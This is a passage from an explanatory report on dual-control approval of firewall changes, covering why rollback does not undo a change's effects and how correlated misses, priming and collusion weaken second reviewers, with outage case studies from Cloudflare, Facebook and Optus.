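A protected list can also lock out honest administrators. If two of three approvers leave and every change needs two approvals, the last approver cannot authorise replacements. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) describes test requests that let administrators find inactive or unreachable approvers before an urgent request arrives. Snowflake's support staff can intervene after a formal request, so the control's strength also depends on how well they verify the requester.

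The approval policy needs at least as much protection as the changes it covers. Snowflake requires every policy to protect itself from unapproved changes. IBM turns dual authorization on by default, and a configuration administrator can turn it off only if a second one agrees. When dual authorization is off, security administrators can approve their own changes to roles. Juniper's workflow is off by default. Once it is on, turning it off deletes the existing change requests, and Juniper's overview does not mention a second approval for doing this.

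The executor's software needs protection too, because an engineer who can replace it can remove its checks. Google verifies code and configuration when its staff deploy them, partly to prevent an employee acting alone from accessing user data.

Someone who gets around all these controls may also try to erase the evidence. The 2025 device-management guide calls for recording the full text of privileged commands, protecting those records from alteration and deletion, and copying them to another system. The separate copy helps only if the firewall's administrators cannot edit it. Traffic logs cannot replace these records, because they may show that 10.20.9.17 connected to the payments database but not who allowed the connection. Each log entry can include a digest of the previous one, so that an altered entry no longer matches the digest stored in the next. An intruder with full control of the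 log could recompute every later digest, so a separate team should keep its own copy of the latest one.

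## Why undoing a network change does not undo its effects

When a bad rule gets past the approvers, the usual remedy is rollback, which restores the previous configuration. Suppose both approvers miss the mistyped range, and version 42 of the rule set lets all of 10.20.0.0/16 reach the payments database. Somebody notices the next morning, and an engineer reinstalls version 41 within a minute. This removes the bad rule, but an intruder who connected to the database overnight may still be connected, and any card numbers they copied are now on a computer the company does not control.

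Engineers can usually restore a network's configuration, which is the text of its rules and settings, directly. The change may also have disrupted the network's running state, which includes the connections that devices are carrying and the routes they are using, and repairing that can take hours of further work. Changing firewall settings cannot reverse harm outside the network, such as a customer losing data or a caller failing to reach an ambulance.

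### Restoring the earlier configuration

Undoing a change does not always restore even the configuration. Cisco's Security Cloud Control, a program for managing firewalls from one place, can edit security groups on AWS. If it fails to apply a change, it tries to restore the earlier settings, but Cisco's *Delete a Security Group Rule* calls this a "best-effort" attempt that might fail, because AWS does not keep a saved state.

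A saved copy may also contain the fault. Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which directs web traffic to customers' applications, sends each new configuration to its servers in stages and checks their health at every stage. When a rollout finishes, the system saves that configuration as the "last known good" version for automatic rollback. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe a faulty configuration that passed every check in October 2025 because it caused a crash only later, during a delayed cleanup step. By then the system had saved the faulty version as the good one. Recovering from such crashes meant reloading hundreds of thousands of configurations from scratch, which took about four and a half hours.

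In other cases the saved version is sound but out of date. Suppose one engineer blocks an infected laptop in version 43, and another adds a rule for a new payroll application in version 44. Reinstalling version 41 removes the mistyped rule from version 42, but it also unblocks the laptop and cuts off the payroll application. Some products roll back this way by design. IP Infusion's *Commit Rollback*, a guide to the company's software for network devices, describes a command that undoes every change made after the one the engineer names.

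The engineer could delete only the bad rule, but other traffic may now depend on it. Suppose the list once had a separate rule for backup servers at 10.20.7.0/24, and somebody deleted it after version 42 because the wide rule already allowed the same traffic. Deleting the wide rule would now stop the backups.

Once other changes have followed, a rollback is a new change with its own effects. The approvers of version 42 can approve a return to version 41 in advance, but they have judged only the step from 42 back to 41. If the firewall has reached version 44, the executor's version check should reject the old approval, and two people should review the current rule list.

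### Connections that outlast their rule

On a stateful firewall, removing a rule stops new connections, but products differ in what they do with those already in the table.

In an AWS security group, a tracked connection continues after a rule change until it times out, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking*. By default, an established TCP connection times out after five idle days on most types of virtual machine and after 350 idle seconds on most of the newest generation. AWS advises customers with long-lived connections to send small "keep-alive" messages less than five minutes apart, and an intruder can do the same to avoid either limit.

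Removing a rule in AWS can leave existing connections open, depending on whether AWS tracks them. If a rule admits traffic from every address on the internet and another allows all replies, AWS generally doesn't track those connections, and they drop as soon as an engineer removes the rule. AWS does track connections admitted by a narrower rule, such as one for 10.20.0.0/16, so they survive its removal. Rollback can therefore cut intruders off more cleanly when the rule was open to the whole internet than when it was narrower, even though the open rule is the worse mistake.

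Connections on Linux can also continue after the rules that allowed them are removed. SUSE's *Security Group allowing traffic to VM doesn't seem to be reset* describes a test on OpenStack, software for running private clouds, with the Linux packet filter iptables. A virtual machine did not reply to test messages until an administrator attached a security group that allowed them, and it kept replying after the administrator detached the group. SUSE calls this an expected result of connection tracking.

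stanzgy, in *remove secgroup rule won't cut off existed connections*, reported the same problem with a remote login session. Developers of OpenStack's computing component classed the request as a wish and marked it "Won't Fix". For a different OpenStack firewall, a 2016 fix described in OpenStack's *Existing connections are not dropped with ovs-firewall when rule is removed* breaks a connection when an administrator removes the rule that allowed it. Huawei Cloud's *Does a New Security Group Rule or Network ACL Rule Take Effect* describes a mixture, in which changes to inbound rules affect existing connections immediately but changes to outbound rules affect only new ones.

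After removing the payments rule, an engineer may therefore have to end the intruder's session separately. On AWS, a network access control list can do this because it is stateless. If the list allows 10.20.4.0/24 and then blocks the rest of 10.20.0.0/16, the application stays connected while everyone else in the wide range loses access. A database administrator can also disconnect sessions from addresses outside the approved range. Approvers who know how the product behaves can ask for these steps in the rollback plan before approving the change.

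### When other systems have already reacted

Other machines respond to a change while it is in force, and restoring the configuration may not reverse what they did. Two outages at Cloudflare, which carries and protects internet traffic for other organisations, show how much repair work this can leave. Both involved the border gateway protocol (BGP), which networks use to announce the address ranges they can reach. If a network withdraws its announcement for a range and no other network announces it, traffic cannot reach those addresses.

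On 14 July 2025, a configuration change withdrew the addresses of 1.1.1.1, Cloudflare's public service for translating website names into network addresses. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers reverted the change at 22:20, and traffic soon returned to about 77 per cent of its earlier level. But about 23 per cent of the company's edge servers had already automatically removed settings they needed to handle that traffic. Cloudflare normally restores such settings over several hours to avoid causing new faults, but this time engineers tested the repair in a few locations and then sped it up. Traffic was back to normal by 22:54.

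The second outage took much longer to repair. Some customers bring their own address ranges to Cloudflare, which announces them on their behalf. In February 2026 the company released an automated task to delete ranges that customers no longer wanted there. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the task queried a database for ranges awaiting deletion but left that condition's value empty. The database software treated the query as a request for every range, and the task began deleting them all.

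An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes, by which time Cloudflare had withdrawn about 1,100 ranges. This prevented further deletions but did not restore the ranges already withdrawn. Many customers had lost only their announcements and could switch them back on from Cloudflare's dashboard. Laravel (2026), whose hosting service was affected, tried this at about 19:40 but found its ranges locked until Cloudflare released them. Engineers restored about 800 ranges at around 20:20 by reversing the withdrawals.

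The task had also deleted the settings that connected each of the remaining 300 or so ranges to a Cloudflare service. Engineers had to recover those settings and send them to every machine at the edge of the network, which they finished at 23:03. By the published timeline, repairing 50 minutes of deletions took 4 hours and 17 minutes. Tuber and Trumic put the incident's total length at 6 hours and 7 minutes, an hour more than their timeline adds up to.

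Cloudflare kept customers' chosen settings and the live state of its network in the same database, which made a manual rollback harder. Tuber and Trumic say the company will separate the two and take snapshots that it can restore almost instantly. Customers will be unable to make changes while an old snapshot is in use, which avoids some conflicts with later changes but delays those changes.

A successful rollback can also cause a new outage. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an automated security job on 2 February that was meant to turn off unneeded anonymous access to storage. Because of faulty data, it also blocked access to storage from which virtual machines fetch software while starting up. Engineers restored access region by region and finished at about 00:30 the next day. But blocked tasks across the platform had begun to resume simultaneously, and their requests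 overwhelmed a service that gives programs their login credentials.

Failed requests triggered retries, which added more load. Microsoft added capacity to the service twice without success, then removed all its traffic and restored it gradually. The second outage lasted from 00:08 to 06:05, nearly as long as the first. Engineers who reopened a blocked path to the payments database might face a smaller version of this problem if hundreds of waiting applications reconnected at once.

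### When a change locks out the people who could reverse it

Engineers often manage a firewall over the same network that it filters. If a new rule blocks their connection, they cannot use that connection to restore the earlier configuration, even if it is intact. Organisations may keep a separate route, known as out-of-band access, for such emergencies.

Facebook lost both routes on 4 October 2021. Its data centres communicate over a backbone, a private network of fibre-optic cables. According to Facebook (2021), someone doing routine maintenance issued a command to assess the backbone's available capacity and unintentionally took down every connection in it. A software tool that audits such commands failed to block this one because of a bug. When Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked about the tool, a company spokesman referred it to the published account. That account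 doesn't mention anyone approving the command, so the outage doesn't show whether a second person would have noticed the danger.

An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Servers at Facebook's smaller facilities translate its website names into network addresses. They stop announcing themselves to the internet when they cannot reach the data centres, because that usually means their own connection is faulty. When the backbone went down, they withdrew their announcements, so nobody outside could find Facebook even though the servers were still working.

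The failure of name translation also broke many of the internal tools that engineers used to investigate outages. With normal and out-of-band access both down, Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres. The company had made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even with physical access, so it took extra time before the engineers could get inside, confirm the fault and restore the backbone.

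The engineers still could not turn everything back on at once. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have put electrical systems and other equipment at risk or caused new crashes. They increased the load gradually, drawing on drills in which the company takes a service or a whole region offline, though they had never rehearsed losing the entire backbone.

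Facebook considers the slower recovery acceptable in return for better everyday security. Dual control can involve a similar trade-off, because the approval system may run on the network that has failed. If the approvers cannot log in, the executor will block the repair like any other unapproved change. Emergency access therefore has to work without the failed network.

### How timed rollback works

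Timed rollback prevents many lockouts by having the device reverse the change itself. RFC 6241, the 2011 standard for a protocol that programs use to configure network devices, calls it confirmed commit. To commit a configuration is to put it into force. Hansford (2013), in *RFC Errata*, quotes the relevant section, which requires the device to reverse a provisional change unless someone confirms it in time. The procedure has five steps:

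1. The engineer prepares a new configuration and tells the device to commit it provisionally.
2. The device puts the new configuration into force, keeps the earlier one and starts a timer. The section Hansford quotes sets a default of 600 seconds, or ten minutes.
3. The engineer checks that the device is still reachable and that the change works.
4. To keep the change, the engineer sends an ordinary commit before the timer runs out.
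5. If no confirmation arrives, the device restores the earlier configuration.

The last step can end a lockout because it needs no connection to the engineer. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes the same ten-minute default in Junos, the company's operating system for network devices. From the command line, an engineer types "commit confirmed" to start the trial and, as Juniper explains elsewhere, "commit" or "commit check" to keep the change. A timer might have restored the connections on Facebook's backbone routers without a site visit, but only if the command, which Facebook has not identified, was a configuration change that the timer could reverse.

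If the engineer's session ends before the timer runs out, the device must restore the earlier configuration at once, unless the engineer chose an option called "persist". Participants discuss this rule in *RFC 6241 Ambiguity*, a 2019 mailing list exchange at the IETF, which publishes the standard. With "persist", the trial continues until someone confirms or cancels it or the time runs out. A second engineer could therefore check the change and confirm it from another session. That would be a useful test, but it is not dual control, because the change is already live when the second engineer reviews it.

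Overlapping provisional commits can make it unclear which state a device should restore. In IETF's *Confirmed commit* (2013), Andy Bierman asks about a setting that does not exist until one provisional commit sets it to 20. A second commit changes it to 30 before anyone has confirmed the first. When the timer runs out, the device could return the setting to 20 or remove it, and Bierman found the standard's wording confusing on this point. On a firewall, the wrong choice could leave an unconfirmed rule in force. An executor can avoid the ambiguity by queueing other changes until someone has confirmed or cancelled the current one.

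The protection also depends on what people check before they confirm. In *junos config commit question*, from the NANOG mailing list for network operators, one engineer says he starts a five-minute trial and sets a kitchen timer for three minutes. When it beeps, he presses Enter a few times to make sure he still has access, then confirms. This catches some lockouts, but a stateful firewall may keep passing traffic for an existing session while refusing a new one, so opening a second session before confirming is a better test.

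Some management software checks even less. According to Juniper's *Confirmed-commit from Junos Space Network Management Platform*, the platform sends its second message immediately after the first. This shows that the software can still reach the device, but leaves no time to find out whether the new rule exposes a database.

### Errors that nobody notices in time

A change that wrongly blocks access usually draws complaints, so timed rollback works well for such errors if someone is watching. But the complaints can be slow to reach the right people. iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage* reports that after a firewall upgrade at Optus, an Australian telecoms company, failed emergency calls went unrecognised for about 13 hours. Restoring the service did not help callers who had needed an ambulance during those hours.

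A change that wrongly opens access draws no complaints. With the mistyped payments rule, the engineer might start a ten-minute trial, see the application connect and confirm the change after one minute. Confirming it would stop the timer, and all 65,536 addresses would keep their access.

Ten minutes of access may be too much anyway. Suppose the engineer never confirms, and the device removes the rule when the timer runs out. An intruder already inside the wide range, with a stolen database password, could copy data throughout the trial. Over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second, the total would be:

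100 megabits a second × 600 seconds = 60,000 megabits

60,000 ÷ 8 = 7,500 megabytes, or 7.5 gigabytes

This assumes that the intruder is ready when the rule takes effect and uses the full speed of the connection, so most real losses would be smaller. But 7.5 gigabytes is enough for about 187 bytes on each of the 40 million payment cards in NSA's retail example. The card numbers alone, at 16 digits each and one byte per digit, would come to 640 megabytes and take 51 seconds to copy, so even a one-minute timer would run out too late to protect them.

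The calculation also holds only if access ends with the trial. If the firewall leaves the intruder's connection open after the rule is removed, the transfer can continue at 45 gigabytes an hour. The intruder may also have created a new database account in those ten minutes, or installed software that connects outward through a permitted route. The company then has to search its systems, replace passwords and perhaps rebuild machines, none of which a firewall rollback will do. It may not know to look, since an authorised application and a thief with a valid password can look alike in the firewall's logs.

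Some faults have no effect until another change activates them. Cloudflare's July 2025 outage began with a mistake on 6 June, when engineers preparing an unused service accidentally linked the 1.1.1.1 addresses to it. The live network did not change, so no alerts fired. The mistake took effect 38 days later, when someone attached a test location to that service. Anyone checking the original change for ten minutes would have seen nothing wrong and confirmed it.

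### Whether good rollback makes approval unnecessary

Some engineers might argue that an organisation should focus on quick rollback and let changes go ahead without prior approval, because reviewers miss faults and delay good changes, while an automatic system can monitor a change and reverse it in minutes. Cloudflare's outages lend this some support. Several engineers had peer-reviewed the release involved in the July 2025 outage, and the faulty deletion task had passed code review before the February 2026 outage. Cloudflare has since moved most internal configuration changes to a gradual rollout, with live health monitoring that can detect a problem and revert the change before it affects customers' traffic.

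Automatic recovery can also be faster than manual repair. A later entry in Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a failure of gateways, the devices that connect customers' own networks to Microsoft's cloud. On 30 September, some gateways restarted during an update and could not fetch their configurations from an overloaded central service. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, they loaded the last good configurations they had stored locally and reconnected. Engineers did not identify the cause of the slowdown in the central service, an earlier change, until 23:55, nearly three and a half hours after the trouble began. They began reversing the change at 01:15 and finished an hour later.

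Quick rollback shortens only the last part of an incident, after the fault has been detected and the change to reverse has been identified. In the July 2025 outage, Cloudflare's alerts fired nine minutes after traffic began to fall, so a faster repair would have removed much of the disruption. But if nobody notices the payments rule for 90 days, cutting the rollback from an hour to a minute shortens the exposure by only about 0.05 per cent.

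Organisations can therefore rely on rollback for changes that meet four conditions. A mistake would show up quickly in the organisation's monitoring, and the harm done before then would be small and repairable. Restoring the configuration would also restore the running state, or engineers would have a tested way to repair it. The rollback would work even if the change cut off the engineers' access. An organisation that sorts its changes into tiers could let one engineer apply such changes with a rollback timer and no prior approval.

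Removing an old rule for an internal website that displays the canteen menu would probably qualify. If somebody still uses the site, they will complain or a monitor will report the failure, and they can wait ten minutes for the menu. The engineer should start the trial when people use the site, since a test at 3 a.m. could pass because nobody tried to connect. Blocking an unused path to a hospital's medication system would not qualify, even though it also narrows access, because someone may need that path in an emergency.

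Opening access to the payments database does not meet the first two conditions, and turning off the firewall's alerts does not meet the first. Changes to management routes can qualify if a timer on the device has worked in tests. Facebook's experience is a reason to test the separate emergency route too.

These conditions concern honest mistakes. A malicious engineer can confirm a timed change as easily as an honest engineer can, or finish copying the data before the timer runs out. The malicious engineer may even prefer the timer, because it restores the original rule automatically and leaves less for anyone who later reviews the firewall to find.

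## How much a second reviewer catches

Rolling back a firewall rule cannot recover stolen card numbers, so the owner of the payments database relies on its approvers to spot a bad rule before it takes effect. A second approver adds protection only by catching faults that the first one misses. The amount of added protection depends on whether the two overlook the same faults and whether each is less careful because the other is also checking. There is little direct evidence from firewall teams, and the closest evidence comes from a telephone outage, hospital wards and laboratory games about bribery.

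### The arithmetic of two misses

Suppose two reviewers each miss a fraction m of the faulty changes they see, and a change goes ahead only if both approve it. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer misses a fraction m of the faulty changes that got past the first, so a fraction m² of all faulty changes gets past both.

Reviewers with the same training and the same documents tend to overlook the same faults, a problem known as correlated misses. The correlation, r, measures how strong the tendency is. At r = 0, one reviewer's miss has no bearing on the other's. At r = 1, they miss exactly the same faults. In between, once the first reviewer has missed a fault, the chance that the second misses it too rises from m to m + r(1 − m). The share that both miss is therefore:

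m × [m + r(1 − m)] = m² + r·m(1 − m)

In this example, 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and each reviewer misses 30 per cent of faults when working carefully. These figures and the correlations in the table are illustrative.

| Review | Faults missed | Faulty changes let through |
|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 30% | 6 |
| Two careful reviewers, r = 0 | 9% | 1.8 |
| Two careful reviewers, r = 0.5 | 19.5% | 3.9 |
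| Two careful reviewers, r = 1 | 30% | 6 |
| Two relaxed reviewers, m = 0.55, r = 0 | 30% | 6 |
| Two relaxed reviewers, m = 0.42, r = 0.5 | 30% | 6 |

An independent second reviewer stops 70 per cent of the faulty changes that the first reviewer misses. If the two reviewers' misses are correlated at r = 0.5, the second reviewer stops only 35 per cent.

### Why two people overlook the same faults

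Reviewers can have correlated misses even if they never speak to each other, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose 15 of the 20 faulty changes contain an obvious fault, which any reviewer misses 10 per cent of the time, and five contain a subtle one, which any reviewer misses 90 per cent of the time. One reviewer lets through 1.5 obvious faults and 4.5 subtle ones on average, which makes six, as before. Two reviewers working separately let through:

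15 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9² = 0.15 + 4.05 = 4.2

This is slightly worse than the result for r = 0.5. A third reviewer of the same kind would lower the figure only to about 3.7, because nearly all the remaining faults are ones that people with this training rarely see.

In the payments example, a wrong port number is easy to spot if the ticket gives the correct one. It is harder to notice that a colleague's pending change will delete the rule that makes this one safe. Other faults can't be found by comparing the draft with the ticket. If the engineer who typed 10.20.0.0/16 pasted the same range into the ticket, the two will match, however carefully both approvers read them.

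A company can estimate both m and r by planting faults in a sample of drafts and having two people review each draft without conferring. If each reviewer misses 30 of 100 planted faults, and both miss the same 20, then r = (0.20 − 0.09) ÷ 0.21, or about 0.52. The executor must refuse the planted changes even if both reviewers approve them. Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual, so the company should spread the faults over months of ordinary work. Past approval records are a poor substitute because faults that both reviewers missed stay unrecorded until they cause trouble.

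### When each reviewer relies on the other

The formula holds m constant, but a reviewer may read less carefully when somebody else is going to check the same change. If their misses are independent, two reviewers who each miss more than about 55 per cent of faults let through more faulty changes than one careful reviewer who misses 30 per cent, since 0.55² is about 0.30. If r = 0.5, the threshold falls to about 42 per cent.

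The damage is smaller if only one reviewer relaxes. If the second approves everything but the first still catches 70 per cent of faults, the company is no worse protected than it was with one reviewer. But both may relax, because the first knows that a second will follow and the second can often see that the first has approved. The proposer may also check drafts less thoroughly. At r = 0.5, a rise from 20 to 31 faulty drafts per 1,000 would cancel the second reviewer's contribution even if both reviewers stayed careful.

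Psychologists call this loss of effort social loafing. In a 1979 experiment, Latané, Williams and Harkins asked people to shout as loudly as they could. Those who believed that one other person was shouting with them reached about 82 per cent of the volume they reached alone. Shouting differs greatly from reading firewall rules, so this result cannot give a value for m. Later experiments found that the effect shrank or vanished when participants thought that others could identify their individual contributions. This suggests recording what each approver checked, as well as that two people approved.

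### Three reviewers at Optus

The Optus outage, in which failed emergency calls went unrecognised for about 13 hours, began with a procedure that three people had reviewed. Engineers from Nokia, a contractor, were upgrading the software on 18 firewalls. The first 15 upgrades went well, but the sixteenth, on 18 September 2025, blocked calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number. Optus's board asked Kerry Schott to investigate and published her report in December 2025. Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about system failures, summarises the report in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*.

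TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, carries the trade newsletter CommsDay's detailed account of the report. The firewall was at an exchange in South Australia. Engineers can normally upgrade that type without isolating it from traffic, and they had not isolated any of the previous six. This time an Optus engineer decided to isolate it as a precaution, which meant locking a gateway that handled calls. The engineer checked the idea with a colleague before approving it. Locking a gateway is safe only if engineers first divert its traffic, and the instructions Optus sent to Nokia did not make that step clear.

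On 17 September, Nokia staff chose a procedure from 2022 that had no step for diverting traffic. Engineers had used a newer procedure at the same exchange weeks earlier. According to iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia*, Optus told a parliamentary inquiry that three Nokia employees reviewed the outdated document and none of them noticed that the step was missing.

Nokia also classified the work as both urgent and "no impact", so the change skipped a deeper engineering review and never reached the senior change board. The people most likely to look at the plan from a different angle therefore did not review it. If reviewers use the proposer's risk rating to decide how closely to look, one wrong rating can weaken every later check.

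After engineers locked the gateway, ordinary calls soon went through by other routes, but most emergency calls did not, because each one needed a new registration with the network. Nokia staff dismissed the first alert as a side effect of the planned work. After a second alert, Optus asked whether the firewall work had caused it, but nobody investigated. The engineers who checked the result did not notice that call failures were rising. Optus's monitoring of emergency calls combined figures from the whole country, which hid the regional failure.

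By TelSoc's figures, 150 of 605 emergency callers got through and 455, about 75 per cent, did not. Optus had earlier told the inquiry that calls from all 605 numbers failed. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that early accounts linked the outage to four deaths, while its *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026) puts the number at two.

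One outage is not enough to show that the reviewers' misses were correlated. If three people each missed 30 per cent of faults independently, all three would still miss 2.7 per cent, or about one fault in 37. Investigators also study the changes that went wrong and seldom count the faults that reviewers stopped. Still, the three Nokia engineers had an obvious source of shared error, because all three read a document that lacked the essential step. A missing step is harder to notice than a wrong one because there is nothing on the page to question. Comparing the document with the newer procedure would have shown them the difference.

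### Whether the engineers or the process failed

Schott attributes the mistakes to a lack of care and a failure to follow procedure. Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, took a similar view, telling the inquiry that the outage was "not a control failure" but a failure of personnel, according to Information Age's *Deadly wrong Optus grilled over fatal Triple Zero outage*. The company's chairman later said Optus would impose financial penalties on staff it held accountable and dismiss some where appropriate.

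The report lists the engineer's locking of the gateway as one of ten mistakes. Hochstein objects that the engineer was following the procedure that colleagues had chosen and reviewed. He also criticises Schott for not asking why the old procedure seemed right to the people who chose it, or why the missing step was so hard for three reviewers to see. He acknowledges that he does not know what limits she worked under, and that she may have had no access to the people who could answer.

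The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they refer to different procedures. Nobody followed Optus' established practice of diverting traffic before locking a gateway, which iTnews' *Optus says traffic not diverted away from firewall before upgrade* describes, but the engineer did follow the document for that night's work. Hochstein goes too far in saying that none of the ten mistakes departed from process, since choosing an outdated document and missing planning meetings could both count as departures. But Rue's claim is harder to defend, because a review exists to catch individuals' mistakes. When three reviewers in a row let the same mistake through, the control has failed too.

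A company that blames carelessness will probably discipline the reviewers or add a fourth, who would receive the same document. If it looks instead at what the reviewers were given, it might withdraw old procedures and show each proposed procedure beside the last one that worked. TelSoc also reports Schott's concern that poor morale in Nokia's offshore operations may have discouraged staff from challenging errors. The threat of dismissal could make reviewers read more carefully, but it could also make them slower to admit missing something.

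Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, has taken Optus Mobile to court over the outage. It alleges 1,005 breaches of the obligations to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to it. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per breach, so the total could in theory exceed A$251 million. The Business Times' *Australian regulator commences court proceedings against Singtel’s Optus* (2026) dates the filing to 30 July 2026. Optus said then that it was reviewing the claims and would respond in due course. The case concerns the calls that failed, so a ruling may do little to settle whether three reviews were enough.

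### What hospitals have learned from double checks

Hospitals offer better statistics on second checks. Many require a second nurse to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. Nurses give thousands of doses, so researchers can compare those that one nurse checked with those that two did.

A second nurse can check a dose in two ways. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription, works out the dose and only then compares it with what the first nurse prepared. In a primed check, the first nurse reveals the answer, for example by holding up a syringe and asking, "This is 5 millilitres, isn't it?" The second nurse may then look for confirmation of that figure without calculating the dose.

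Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (2020). Of the three they rated as good quality, one found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one reported only how often staff followed the policy. None of the 13 measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that two checks were better than one, which is a weaker conclusion than finding that the second check has no effect.

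Westbrook and colleagues (2021) then watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose, and a reviewer who did not know this compared the doses with the patients' records to find errors. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses:

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double check | 36 | 1.0% |
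| Primed double check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

A second nurse took part in more than nine cases out of ten, which was excellent compliance by the hospital's own standard. But the odds of an error were only 11 per cent lower with a double check than without one, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. The data are compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit or slight harm. Only 36 doses were checked independently, which is too few to judge the effect of independent checks.

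Policy did not require a second check for the remaining 1,577 doses, but nurses chose to do one for 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for those doses. Perhaps nurses who ask for a second opinion are unsure about something specific and direct their colleague's attention to it. They may also be more careful in general, in which case the check explains less of the difference. The study could not separate these explanations because the checks were not randomly assigned.

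A small randomised trial by Douglass and colleagues (2018) avoided that problem by planting two errors in a simulated emergency. Among nurses working alone, 54 per cent noticed they had the wrong vial, compared with all of those working in pairs. Nine per cent of the single nurses and 33 per cent of the pairs found the other error, a dose miscalculated for the patient's weight. The trial was too small for precise estimates, and chance could account for the difference in the dosage results. Even so, the pattern resembles the example of obvious and subtle faults, since every pair caught the visible error but most missed the one that required a calculation.

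A firewall approver works under better conditions than a nurse checking a colleague's syringe. The nurse may have to interrupt other work, and someone can still make a mistake after the check, such as setting a pump to the wrong rate. The approver usually has a written change to study, and an executor that compares digests can prevent later alterations. The error figures therefore do not transfer directly, but the problem of priming does. An engineer who sends a colleague a link with "just opening 5432 for the app team, can you approve?" has described the expected answer before the colleague sees the rule. The ticket will then record a second approval, just as the hospital's records would count a primed check as compliance.

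### Whether two people are harder to corrupt

The evidence so far concerns honest mistakes. Dual control should also make it harder to bribe or persuade someone to open access to the payments database, since both people would have to agree. Economists have tested this reasoning in laboratory games, and the results raise doubts about it.

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) had 192 participants play a bribery game for ten rounds. "Four eyes" refers to two people's eyes. One player, the briber, could offer an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could keep the money and do nothing, or pay 4 units to do the briber a favour worth 16. The favour cost the public 24 units, which the experimenter took from other participants or from a donation to Doctors without Borders. Nothing forced the official to do the favour,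 so a selfish official would be expected to keep the bribe without doing it.

In some sessions, two officials decided together. Each first chose privately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choices and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still couldn't agree, the honest choice stood, so either official could block a corrupt deal. If each had decided independently, as a lone official would, corruption should have fallen sharply.

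Corrupt deals succeeded 25 per cent of the time with one official. With two, they succeeded 47 per cent of the time when each received the full bribe and 42 per cent when the officials split it. Correlation alone cannot explain this increase. The formula for joint misses also applies to joint corruption, and if each official is corrupt 25 per cent of the time, it gives at most 25 per cent for both, even at r = 1. Working in pairs must have changed how the players behaved. Bribers offered slightly more to pairs, but the increase was not statistically significant when each official received the full bribe.

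Schikora attributes the result to the pairs' discussions, in which arguments for profit displaced concern for the public. A lone official was often tempted to take the bribe and give nothing back, which ended the briber's trust. Pairs were better at seeing that returning the favour would bring more bribes in later rounds. Two engineers could have a similar conversation if a criminal group were paying both to keep a network path open.

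Results from other experiments are mixed. Bühren, Li, Frank and Qin (2015), who compared participants in China and Germany, also found more corruption when groups decided. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do Two Bribe Less Than One?*, found that requiring a second person made no difference in a single round but led to fewer bribes when the game was repeated. Schikora's game had ten rounds, so repetition alone cannot explain the extra corruption he found. The details of each game, such as who can talk to whom and how the players share the money, probably matter as much as the number of people.

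These results apply best when an outsider bribes both approvers at once and the same two people handle every request. They apply less well to a malicious engineer who has to recruit a colleague and risks exposure by asking. In Schikora's game, both officials received the offer together, neither could report the other, and the only cost of corruption was a fixed 4 units. The stakes were also small, since participants earned between 4 and 25 euros, excluding a fee for attending.

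The games also do not cover an intruder who has taken over one engineer's account. The second person then has no bribe to share and no reason to cooperate, so the experiments are not evidence against using dual control to stop such an intruder. They do weaken the claim that a second approver makes corruption unlikely simply because two people must agree. Rotating the duty, as NIST suggests, would help against bribery, especially if the company picks approvers at random, so that an outsider does not know in advance whom to pay.

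### What makes a second review independent

Two approvers are independent to the extent that each has a good chance of catching a fault the other misses. Dual control requires separate names and accounts, but these do not make the approvers independent. The approvers also need to reach their judgements in different ways, starting with different sources of information.

For the payments rule, the second approver should start from the application team's original request, not the proposer's summary. The request covers 256 servers, so the approver can write down 10.20.4.0/24 and port 5432 before opening the draft, then see that the mistyped /16 doesn't match. A nurse does the same kind of check by calculating a dose before looking at the syringe. To catch an error in the request itself, the approver needs another source, such as the company's server inventory, because two people who compare the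 draft with the same faulty request will both approve it.

The approvers should also decide before seeing each other's decisions. The system can hide the first decision and any comments until the second person has decided. This removes one reason to check less carefully, though each approver will still know there is another. If they disagree, they can confer afterwards, and the change should wait while they do. Schikora's officials also made private choices first, but they could change a refusal to agreement in the discussion that followed. A company that wants protection against pressure as well as mistakes should therefore keep the original refusal on record and ask for a reason if the approver withdraws it.

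Different expertise can be worth more than greater skill. Return to the 15 obvious and five subtle faults, and replace the second reviewer with a specialist in how rules interact. Suppose the specialist misses 60 per cent of the obvious faults but only 20 per cent of the subtle ones. Working alone, the specialist would let through ten of the 20 faulty changes, compared with six for the ordinary reviewer. Yet the ordinary reviewer and the specialist together let through:

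15 × 0.1 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8

Two ordinary reviewers let through 4.2. A specialist who is a weaker reviewer overall is the better second reviewer here because they look for faults that the first reviewer seldom sees. One approver might compare the rule with the business request while the other examines which machines it would connect. Each must still judge the whole change for dual control to hold. The same applies to software reviewers, since two copies of one language model may share most of their errors.

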